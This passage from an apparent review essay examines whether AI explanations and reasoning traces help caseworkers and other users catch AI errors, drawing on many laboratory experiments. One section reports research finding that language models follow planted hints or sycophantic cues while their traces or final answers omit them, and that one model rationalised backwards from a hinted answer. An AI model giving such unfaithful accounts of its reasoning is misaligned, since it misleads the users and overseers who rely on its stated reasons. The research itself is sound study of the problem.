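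Some explanations allow verification in one direction only. If a proposed route through a maze passes through a wall, that route fails, but another may exist. Benefit rules often work the same way. A caseworker can confirm that the travel costs are deductible with one letter showing a qualifying disability benefit, but to confirm that they are not, she has to rule out every way the applicant could count as elderly or disabled. Fok and Weld consider a related case, a maze with three exits where the question is which one is closest. They conjecture that a route to the AI's chosen exit would not help people much, but the shortest routes to all three would. For a denial, the equivalent explanation would list every way to qualify and what the file shows about each.

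The account predicts that an explanation, however clear or faithful, won't help a person and a system together do better than either would alone unless it lets the person verify the system's answer. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from published experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the pair did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well when they saw the system's answer and confidence without an explanation. These comparisons are a weak test of the account because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. In a stronger test, researchers would classify the explanations before running the experiment.

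### A quoted rule and a hidden judgment

The accounts differ more clearly when we apply them to two rationales for the same denial. One quotes § 273.9, gives the applicant's age with a page number, and lists the disability benefits the system looked for in the file. The other is that the applicant's spending and his records at other agencies together suggest that the fares are not real medical costs, but the caseworker cannot open those records.

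| Account | Quoted rule with page references | Weighing of records she cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Her trust rises or falls with how well the system applies the rule | Her trust depends on whether such records seem suitable evidence, and hardly varies between right and wrong outputs |
| Persuasion | She accepts more outputs, right and wrong | She accepts more outputs, right and wrong, if the text reads equally well |
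| Cost and benefit | She checks if the pages are quick to open and an error matters to her | She accepts if little is at stake, and otherwise redoes the case or asks for the records |
| Verifiability | She gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones | She does no better than with the output alone |

A rationale based on hidden records provides the clearest test of persuasion because people cannot check it. If they accept more wrong outputs with that rationale than with none, its wording has persuaded them. For the rationale that quotes a rule, the useful test cases are errors that people would find by looking at the listed pages. If people still accept those errors, experimenters can make the pages quicker to open or raise the stakes. If people then catch more of the errors, that would support the cost-benefit account.

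### Car prices and job applicants

Two recent experiments examined these mechanisms by asking participants what they thought of the system and recording what they did. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 online participants judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw how much individual features of the car had contributed to it. The researchers tampered with some of the AI's inputs so that half its answers were wrong. They counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The average participant made about 1.0 harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones.

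People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches (a combined +0.43). Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches (a net +0.17). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations may act partly as a persuasive cue.

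The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the model. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not feelings of transparency, trust or responsibility. The plain correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the last car, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it.

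The finding about responsibility still suggests an addition to the cost-benefit account. A caseworker who holds the system responsible for a wrong denial feels less of the loss L, so she has less reason to check.

Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts of how five features had raised or lowered the score. The charts for the low scores contained visible errors, such as one that showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage although the CV showed it was above average.

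People who saw the charts reported understanding the algorithm better, but they found the low scores no more unexpected than other participants did, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. The researchers had expected the charts to make the low scores more surprising, as the understanding account would predict. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. The effect for low scores came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

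Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the charts persuaded people by their mere presence. This doesn't fully fit their data. If the charts acted as a cue of competence, they should also have drawn people toward the accurate scores. Ratings differed from those scores by about 15 points on average, so they could have moved closer. The charts also had no visible effect on reported trust or perceived competence. Perhaps participants took the false bars as extra facts about the applicant and marked him down. A group that saw charts with no useful content would help separate these possibilities. The cost-benefit account explains part of the result, because comparing five bars with a CV is about as much work as judging the CV, so the charts gave people little reason to check, but it doesn't explain why the charts did harm.

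People caught many of the errors without help from the charts. Their ratings differed from the low scores by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. When a score was not what they expected, they trusted the algorithm less and gave ratings further from its score. Surprise statistically accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on trust and part of its effect on the ratings. Operators can be surprised only if they already have some view of the case, which is one argument for interfaces that ask for their decision before showing the score.

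### What a reasoning trace can leave out

For a single decision, faithfulness may matter less than verifiability. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and build the argument afterwards, and that such an argument still helps anyone who can check it. If a system allowed the travel costs because of a statistical quirk but cited the disability letter, a caseworker who read the letter would still reach the right decision for a good reason.

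Over many decisions, faithfulness matters in its own right. A caseworker who learns about the system from reasons that don't drive its outputs will learn the wrong lessons about when to trust it. She also can't detect an improper influence, such as an applicant's name, if the reasons never mention it. And when she can't verify an answer, as with the records at other agencies, she has only the stated reasons to judge it by.

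A trace can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut, in which information in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the trace. A faithful trace should include all the information from the prompt that matters to the answer and be enough to determine the answer. Changing the trace should also change the answer, and if it doesn't, the trace was probably a rationalization.

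*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". Its trace looked like an ordinary calculation, but an analysis of the model's internal processing showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

Researchers often test for this by planting hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

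Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently better. These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Scoring the same traces differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

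The hints that most often went unacknowledged resemble ones that arise in office work. The traces mentioned a Stanford professor's stated preference for an answer in 53.9% of cases, and a statement that the model itself had previously given that answer in 35.5%. A caseworker gives a similar hint when she types "I don't think he qualifies, does he?", and a file with an earlier denial contains another. If the model follows the hint but cites the rules as its reason, she may take its answer as independent confirmation of her own view.

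The operator is even less likely to learn of the hint's influence if the interface hides the trace. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. It may also reflect brevity, since a short answer leaves out most of a long trace, but the operator misses the information either way.

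Models are less likely to use a hint without mentioning it when using it requires computation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models with simple and complex hints. All eleven sometimes used a simple hint without mentioning it, although the rate varied about tenfold between models. With complex hints, this was rare in every model except Qwen3.5-122B, probably because a model has to work through a complex hint in the trace before it can use it. This is encouraging for long calculations, but a name, a leading question or an earlier denial can sway a benefits decision without any calculation.

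Planted hints are also artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions. They instead look for odd behavior in real conversations, edit the prompt, and check whether the behavior changes. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They also found cases where a model's visible reasoning did not reveal what had caused its behavior.

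An agency could run the same kind of test by changing an applicant's name, or removing an earlier denial, and counting how often the output changes. This takes many runs, so a caseworker can't do it for each file. Software that reads a model's internal activity can't yet replace these tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to an AI system that had to predict which edits would change a model's behavior, and it did no better than with only the transcript.

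## Laboratory experiments on explanations and reasoning traces

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a caseworker spot errors. To see how explanations affect decisions, researchers typically show one group only a system's answers and another group the same kind of answers with highlighted words, written reasons or a reasoning trace. If the second group accepts more right answers and rejects more wrong ones, the explanations have helped them tell the two apart. If they accept more of both, the explanations may only have made them less suspicious.

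### When the AI is no better than the person

When an AI is much more accurate than its users, they can raise their accuracy just by accepting more of its answers. In one early experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, while people who saw an AI's answers with explanations were right 75% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People with explanations did not beat the AI alone in any of the recent experiments the paper tabulates.

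Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in a review or a short written justification of an LSAT answer.

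People were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, people got 58.0% of the LSAT questions right alone, 69.5% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 68.5% when they also read an expert's justification. On the beer reviews, where the explanation was highlighting, the figures were 82.0%, 89.0% and 88.0%.

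These averages were close to zero because explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A higher response criterion with unchanged sensitivity would produce roughly this pattern.

### Pooling the experiments

Pooling experiments can reveal a small benefit that a single experiment might miss. Schemmer and colleagues pooled 11 comparisons, with about 1,000 participants in all, of people who saw only an AI's answer and people who also saw an explanation. To combine different tasks, they divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation of individual scores. The pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), which was not statistically significant.

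Results varied widely between tasks. When people chose insulin doses for a diabetes patient, those who saw similar past situations got 73% right and those who saw only the AI's advice got 65%. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, those who saw the rules behind the AI's prediction got 60% right and those who saw only the prediction got 64%. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of explanations in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

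They also report that AI help with explanations works better on text than on tables of data. But they compared it with no help at all, so the difference may only mean that the AI's answers were more useful on the text tasks. The result is therefore not clear evidence that explanations would help with written rules.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the same comparison with three times as many articles (27) and 7,706 participants. The pooled effect was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations. Individual scores in the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. At that spread, the effect amounts to about one more correct decision in a hundred.

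Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or the exclusion of participants after assignment. The effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for highlighted or weighted features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to a case would have changed the output.

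Neither meta-analysis can show whether people became better at catching errors, because both pool overall accuracy. They also mostly cover explanations given as highlights, rules and examples, whereas a caseworker today is more likely to get several paragraphs of fluent text. Newer experiments have tested such text.

### A hiring decision with a missing fact

Operators often have information that the system lacks. A caseworker may have the disability letter on her desk while the system has only the application form. She should then give the system's answer less weight, however sound its reasoning from the form is.

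*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment with 752 online participants. Each participant played a hiring manager and predicted whether the company should hire each of a series of candidates, who were rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right answers, giving the most weight to personality fit (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1.0 for education). Participants could study ten past decisions to work out how much each rating mattered, but they got no feedback on their own predictions.

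For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same two ratings that the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct initial or final decision.

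One group saw only a spinning icon with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation appeared. A second read a short piece of reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument for the same recommendation. The text was a streamlined version of actual reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
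| Agreement when the person had the extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra fact (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups disagreed with the AI more often once they had the extra fact, and their accuracy rose sharply. But the groups that read reasoning disagreed less than the group that didn't, and the extra fact improved their accuracy less. The differences in the last row are significant for both brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and extensive reasoning (p = 0.002).

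When participants and the AI had the same facts, extensive reasoning reduced disagreement from 11.3% to 9.3% of decisions, a drop of about 18%. When participants knew more than the AI, it reduced disagreement from 22.7% to 18.3%, a drop of about 19%. The reasoning therefore eliminated about the same share of disagreements in both conditions, whereas well-calibrated participants would have resisted it more when they knew more than the AI, because their disagreements then had a better basis. The length of the reasoning made no significant difference, which fits the idea that people treat the presence of reasoning as a sign of competence.

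The harm was modest, however. When people had the additional fact, reasoning led to roughly one extra acceptance in every 25 decisions. The loss of 2 to 3 points in the accuracy gain also overstates the damage to their final decisions, because Chen and colleagues measure that gain from each group's own starting point and say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. If it added one point there, for example, a gain 3.2 points smaller would leave the extensive group only 2.2 points behind in the second half.

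The result is hard to dismiss because people knew exactly what the AI was missing, so they were not confused about its abilities. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, which should have protected them from accepting it without thinking. The effect could be larger in an office where the caseworker sees the system's decision first. But a "personality fit" rating is artificial knowledge, and someone who has just read a disability letter might hold more firmly to what they learned from it.

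### Stories about students and incomes

If reasoning makes people accept more of a model's answers, more persuasive writing might strengthen that effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half used facts such as study time, absences and parents' education to predict whether high-school students would pass a class. The other half predicted whether people in old census records earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time.

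Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also read the model's one-paragraph explanation, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Text analyses confirmed that the styles differed, but the extreme version also included exaggerated and manipulative language. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not change significantly as the writing became more persuasive, although the researchers had predicted it would fall. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive text had a similar but weaker effect. Reliance began to fall with the extreme version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and that version also slowed their decisions. In this setting, plain, reasonable prose seems to have persuaded people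 more than rhetoric did.

People can follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate if enough of the extra predictions they accept are wrong. In a yes/no task, accepting one more right prediction adds a correct decision and accepting one more wrong prediction removes one, so accuracy stays level only when the two increases are equal in number. Only about 30% of the predictions were wrong, so the acceptance rate for wrong predictions must have risen more than twice as much, in percentage points, as the rate for right ones. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues is consistent with this, as much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. The changes were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

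The explanations were unlikely to help in this task. Participants could see the same facts as the model, so the paragraph contained no new evidence. Those facts don't determine whether a particular student passes, so even careful reading couldn't have confirmed the prediction. In benefit cases, however, the rule and a complete file usually do determine the answer.

### Exam answers that people could not check

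The experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati is one of the few to compare a full reasoning trace with other kinds of text. Participants who had finished high school received mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for them to solve but familiar enough for them to follow an explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

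The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a defense of the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The summary matters because the leading AI companies usually show users something like it instead of the full trace.

Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted right answers and how often their judgments were correct overall. Since half the answers were wrong, overall accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones. For people who saw only the answer, the rejection rate for wrong answers is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The same calculation gives the other rates in the table, and signal detection formulas then give d′ and c.

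| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| One-sided defense | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

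Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided defenses are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. People who read the full trace had the same accuracy as people who read both sides, and a slightly higher d′. But trace readers had a higher response criterion, so they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

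The paper's claim that traces and defenses increased false trust also conflicts with its own results. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which seems right. People who saw only an answer to a problem they couldn't solve were correct 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Almost any relevant text could improve on that. A caseworker with the rules and the file in front of her has much more to judge an answer by.

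The sample is too small to rank the five kinds of text, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Rejection rates for the two-sided text and the answer alone differ by 6 points, but a difference of up to about 14 points could easily arise by chance. Each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.18, so even the largest gap in d′, between the full trace and the answer alone, is inconclusive. In a second, slightly different set of figures in the paper, people rejected 46% of wrong answers both with the trace and with the answer alone. A reasonable reading is that traces made people accept more right answers but barely changed how often they rejected wrong ones.

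Participants also rated how much each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning. They found the one-sided defense helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 56.5% of the time, although only the trace was written while the model was working out its answer. They accepted 87% of answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of answers whose traces they didn't. Yet the reported rates imply that about 45% of the answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with traces rated unhelpful. If people judged answers by the quality of their traces, they relied on it too heavily. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

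### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations are still appealing. Palod and colleagues compare them to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. For the travel claim, such an explanation might include the applicant's age, which is under 60 and supports a denial, and his disability payments, which rule it out. A caseworker who read both points would be unlikely to miss the letter.

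Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of highlighting in a pilot study in which groups of 50 people judged 50 beer reviews. One group saw highlights only on the words that supported the AI's answer. Another also saw highlights, in a different color, on the words that counted against it. If a review opened with praise and ended in disappointment, the first kind of highlighting might lead a reader to stop after the praise, while the second drew attention to the ending. People who saw both kinds of words highlighted were less likely to accept wrong answers, but they were less accurate overall than people who saw only the supporting words highlighted.

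In the main study by Bansal and colleagues, people who read an expert's arguments for the AI's top two answers got 68.0% of the LSAT questions right, compared with 68.5% for people who read the argument for its top answer alone. When the second argument appeared only if the AI's confidence was low, people got 70.0% right, a difference too small to mean much.

These results, like those from the exam problems, suggest that two-sided text mostly makes people more willing to reject answers. Whether that is good depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers were right and people kept the acceptance and rejection rates in the table. Readers of the full trace would then make about 70 correct judgments, and readers of both sides about 65, because they would reject more right answers. Someone who accepted everything would make 80. The two-sided text would be better than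 the trace only if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These estimates are rough, because people would probably accept more answers as they learned that the system was usually right.

The quality of the opposing argument also matters. If a system overlooked the disability letter when it made its decision, it may overlook the letter again when it argues against that decision. If the file contains no letter, the system still has to write an objection. "The applicant may have a disability that the file does not show" sounds fair, but it would encourage the caseworker who has seen the walking stick to override a correct denial. Giving both sides equal space can also make a nearly certain answer look uncertain.

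Expertise may also change the effect. Among participants in the exam experiment who said they might solve a problem with more time, those who saw both sides judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the solution, those who saw both sides did worse, at 62% compared with 80%. The second comparison rests on very few judgments (62% is what 8 out of 13 would give), so it is only weak evidence that arguments can distract people who don't need them.

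### Model explanations on law-school questions

The best evidence that written reasons can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students in science and engineering ten difficult four-option LSAT questions, along with ChatGPT-5's answer to each. They chose the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the model's answers, while the others also saw an explanation by the model, an expert's explanation, or the probability that the model gave to each option.

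| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student corrected a wrong answer if she rejected the AI's choice and then picked the right option. With the model's explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Simply accepting more answers could not have raised the second rate. Of the 24-point advantage over seeing the answer alone, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Students with the model's explanations were the only group to score above 60%, which they would have reached by accepting every answer.

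This comparison too has a weak baseline. Students who saw only the answer rejected more than a third of the AI's right answers, so anything that made them trust it more could have improved their accuracy a lot. Each group had only 20 students, and everyone answered the same ten questions, so the result may not hold for other questions. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the difference in corrections between the model's explanations and the answer alone is real, but that the smaller differences between the model's explanations and either the expert's explanations or the probabilities could be due to chance. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

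Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

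In a second experiment, 100 students worked on ten puzzles each. Those without help got 24.6% right, and the groups with different kinds of AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who read a language model's explanation accepted 84% of its right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities accepted 76% and corrected 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that probabilities work better for pictures and prose for arguments. None of the added formats led to significantly higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone. The groups also worked on different sets of puzzles, because the researchers had to find six right and four wrong answers from each model.

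### Why text helped on some tasks

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the task explains part of the contrast. An LSAT question is a short passage with an argument, so a reader can compare a written explanation with it sentence by sentence. A reader using a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn each phrase back into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate this cause, since the two tasks also used different models and the explanations differed in quality.

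Their idea fits the verifiability account. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, and a capable student can follow the logic. In the hiring task, the most important fact was missing from the AI's reasoning, and in the student and income task, the available facts didn't determine the outcome. The engineering problems had definite answers, but the researchers deliberately chose participants who couldn't solve them. A careful reader could therefore learn more from the text on the LSAT questions than on the other tasks.

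Being able to check an answer is not enough, though. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave 80 people arithmetic word problems that a school pupil could solve, each with a model's solution. Half the solutions were wrong. One group read ordinary reasoning traces. The other read traces split into steps, each with a goal, assumptions and result, and could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. This design should have made errors easier to find.

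People rated the version with separate steps significantly more useful and easier to use. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who read the ordinary trace, a difference that chance could explain. Only 13 of the 37 people with separate steps ever recognized a wrong solution and corrected it or tried to, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary trace. Schröppel suggests that length may have canceled out the benefits, because the new traces were about three times as long. On such easy problems, reading a long solution may also take more effort than redoing the sum, so the cost-benefit account would predict that many people won't read it closely. The experiment had no group without a trace, so it can't show whether either version was better than the answer alone.

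How Cohen and colleagues obtained their explanations may be the most useful clue. They prompted the model for one or two sentences on each of the four options, rather than a defense of its chosen option, so students could read the model's explanation of the right answer even when it had picked a different one. This approach resembles Fok and Weld's proposal to show the shortest route to every exit of a maze. The explanations were also short, unlike the separate steps in the arithmetic experiment.

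Explaining a second option made no difference in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. But their participants saw arguments for only two of the four options, were already shown the AI's confidence, and accepted its help often enough to score nearly 70%. Neither experiment compared explaining only the chosen answer with explaining every answer while keeping the model, the questions and the length of the text the same. For the travel claim, such a test would compare the three sentences about age with an equally short list covering age and each qualifying disability benefit, and count how many caseworkers open the letter.

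## Laboratory experiments on interface designs

Besides changing the wording of an explanation, a designer can choose when the system's answer appears, what appears beside it, and what the caseworker has to do before accepting it. These choices could matter most when the stated reasons show no sign of a mistake, as with three true sentences about age that leave out a disability letter.

Many experiments report only one kind of mistake. In such an experiment, an interface can look protective when it only makes people warier, as two-sided explanations seemed to do with the exam problems.

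### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick first judgment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general habit of following or disregarding the system. If so, better explanations will have little effect unless something makes people read them.

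The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with estimates of the effect on carbohydrate and flavor. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing one that was fairly low in carbohydrate. In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's output immediately. In the three forcing designs, they either made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

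When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. They identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI identified it 49% of the time for the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The effect was weaker for the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. People followed the wrong advice 30% of the time with the ordinary designs and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that chance could explain.

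Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing improved their accuracy on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so it probably reduced it slightly on the others. The averages imply an accuracy of about 67% with forcing when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the ordinary designs. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it rests on rounded figures, but it suggests that forcing protected people from wrong advice partly by making them more suspicious of all advice.

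Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and liked most. The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who said they enjoy demanding thought went from 2% to 11% correct on the full decision, while other people went from 3% to 6%, a change that was not statistically significant. A 30-second wait per file would add 20 minutes to a queue of forty files.

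### Deciding first

The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the meal experiment can't show how much deciding first achieves by itself. Spillner and colleagues tested this separately in their experiment on predicting which students were at risk of dropping out. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The other half entered their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

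Deciding first made people accept more wrong predictions (p = 0.001), whether or not the screen highlighted supporting facts. In the statistical model, it multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, so someone who would otherwise accept half of them would accept about 61%. It also lengthened the average session from 13.8 to 16.4 minutes. The experiment included only four wrong predictions, so the size of the effect may depend on the four students those predictions were about.

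This surprised Spillner and colleagues, because someone who has already committed to an answer might be expected to stick to it. They suggest that people who had taken time over a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion. A prediction that arrives after a person has weighed the facts may also look like a second opinion, and an unsure person may give it more weight than one shown from the start.

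Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found a similar pattern in a medical task. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

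Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording, and the other half classified the recording before they saw the recommendation. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the final block, every recommendation was wrong, so accuracy was also the rate at which people rejected wrong outputs. The group that classified first got 52% of the recordings in that block right, compared with 65% for the other group.

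The evidence that deciding first did harm here is modest. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a rough calculation from the averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the final block alone. It is safer to conclude that deciding first didn't provide the protection the researchers predicted.

Their other measures suggest why. Among people who classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of those first classifications did not decline, but their confidence did, and it began to fall earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively infer that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed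 it.

People also underrelied on the AI in this experiment. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but people using it were right only 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how often they caught its single error.

Earlier comparisons were more favorable to deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they decided first, and another in which people who decided first performed better than people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation. Neither result shows whether people became better at spotting errors.

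The kind of error may explain some of the conflict. In the meal experiment, the errors were visible. If the AI overlooked the rice, for example, the rice was missing from its list but still on the plate. But no one can tell for certain from a student's record whether she will graduate, and a listener may be unsure about a faint heart murmur. Extra thought should help more when there is something definite to find. The travel claim is like the meals because the disability letter is in the file. But a caseworker who decides first may make the same mistake as the system and then see that its answer matches hers.

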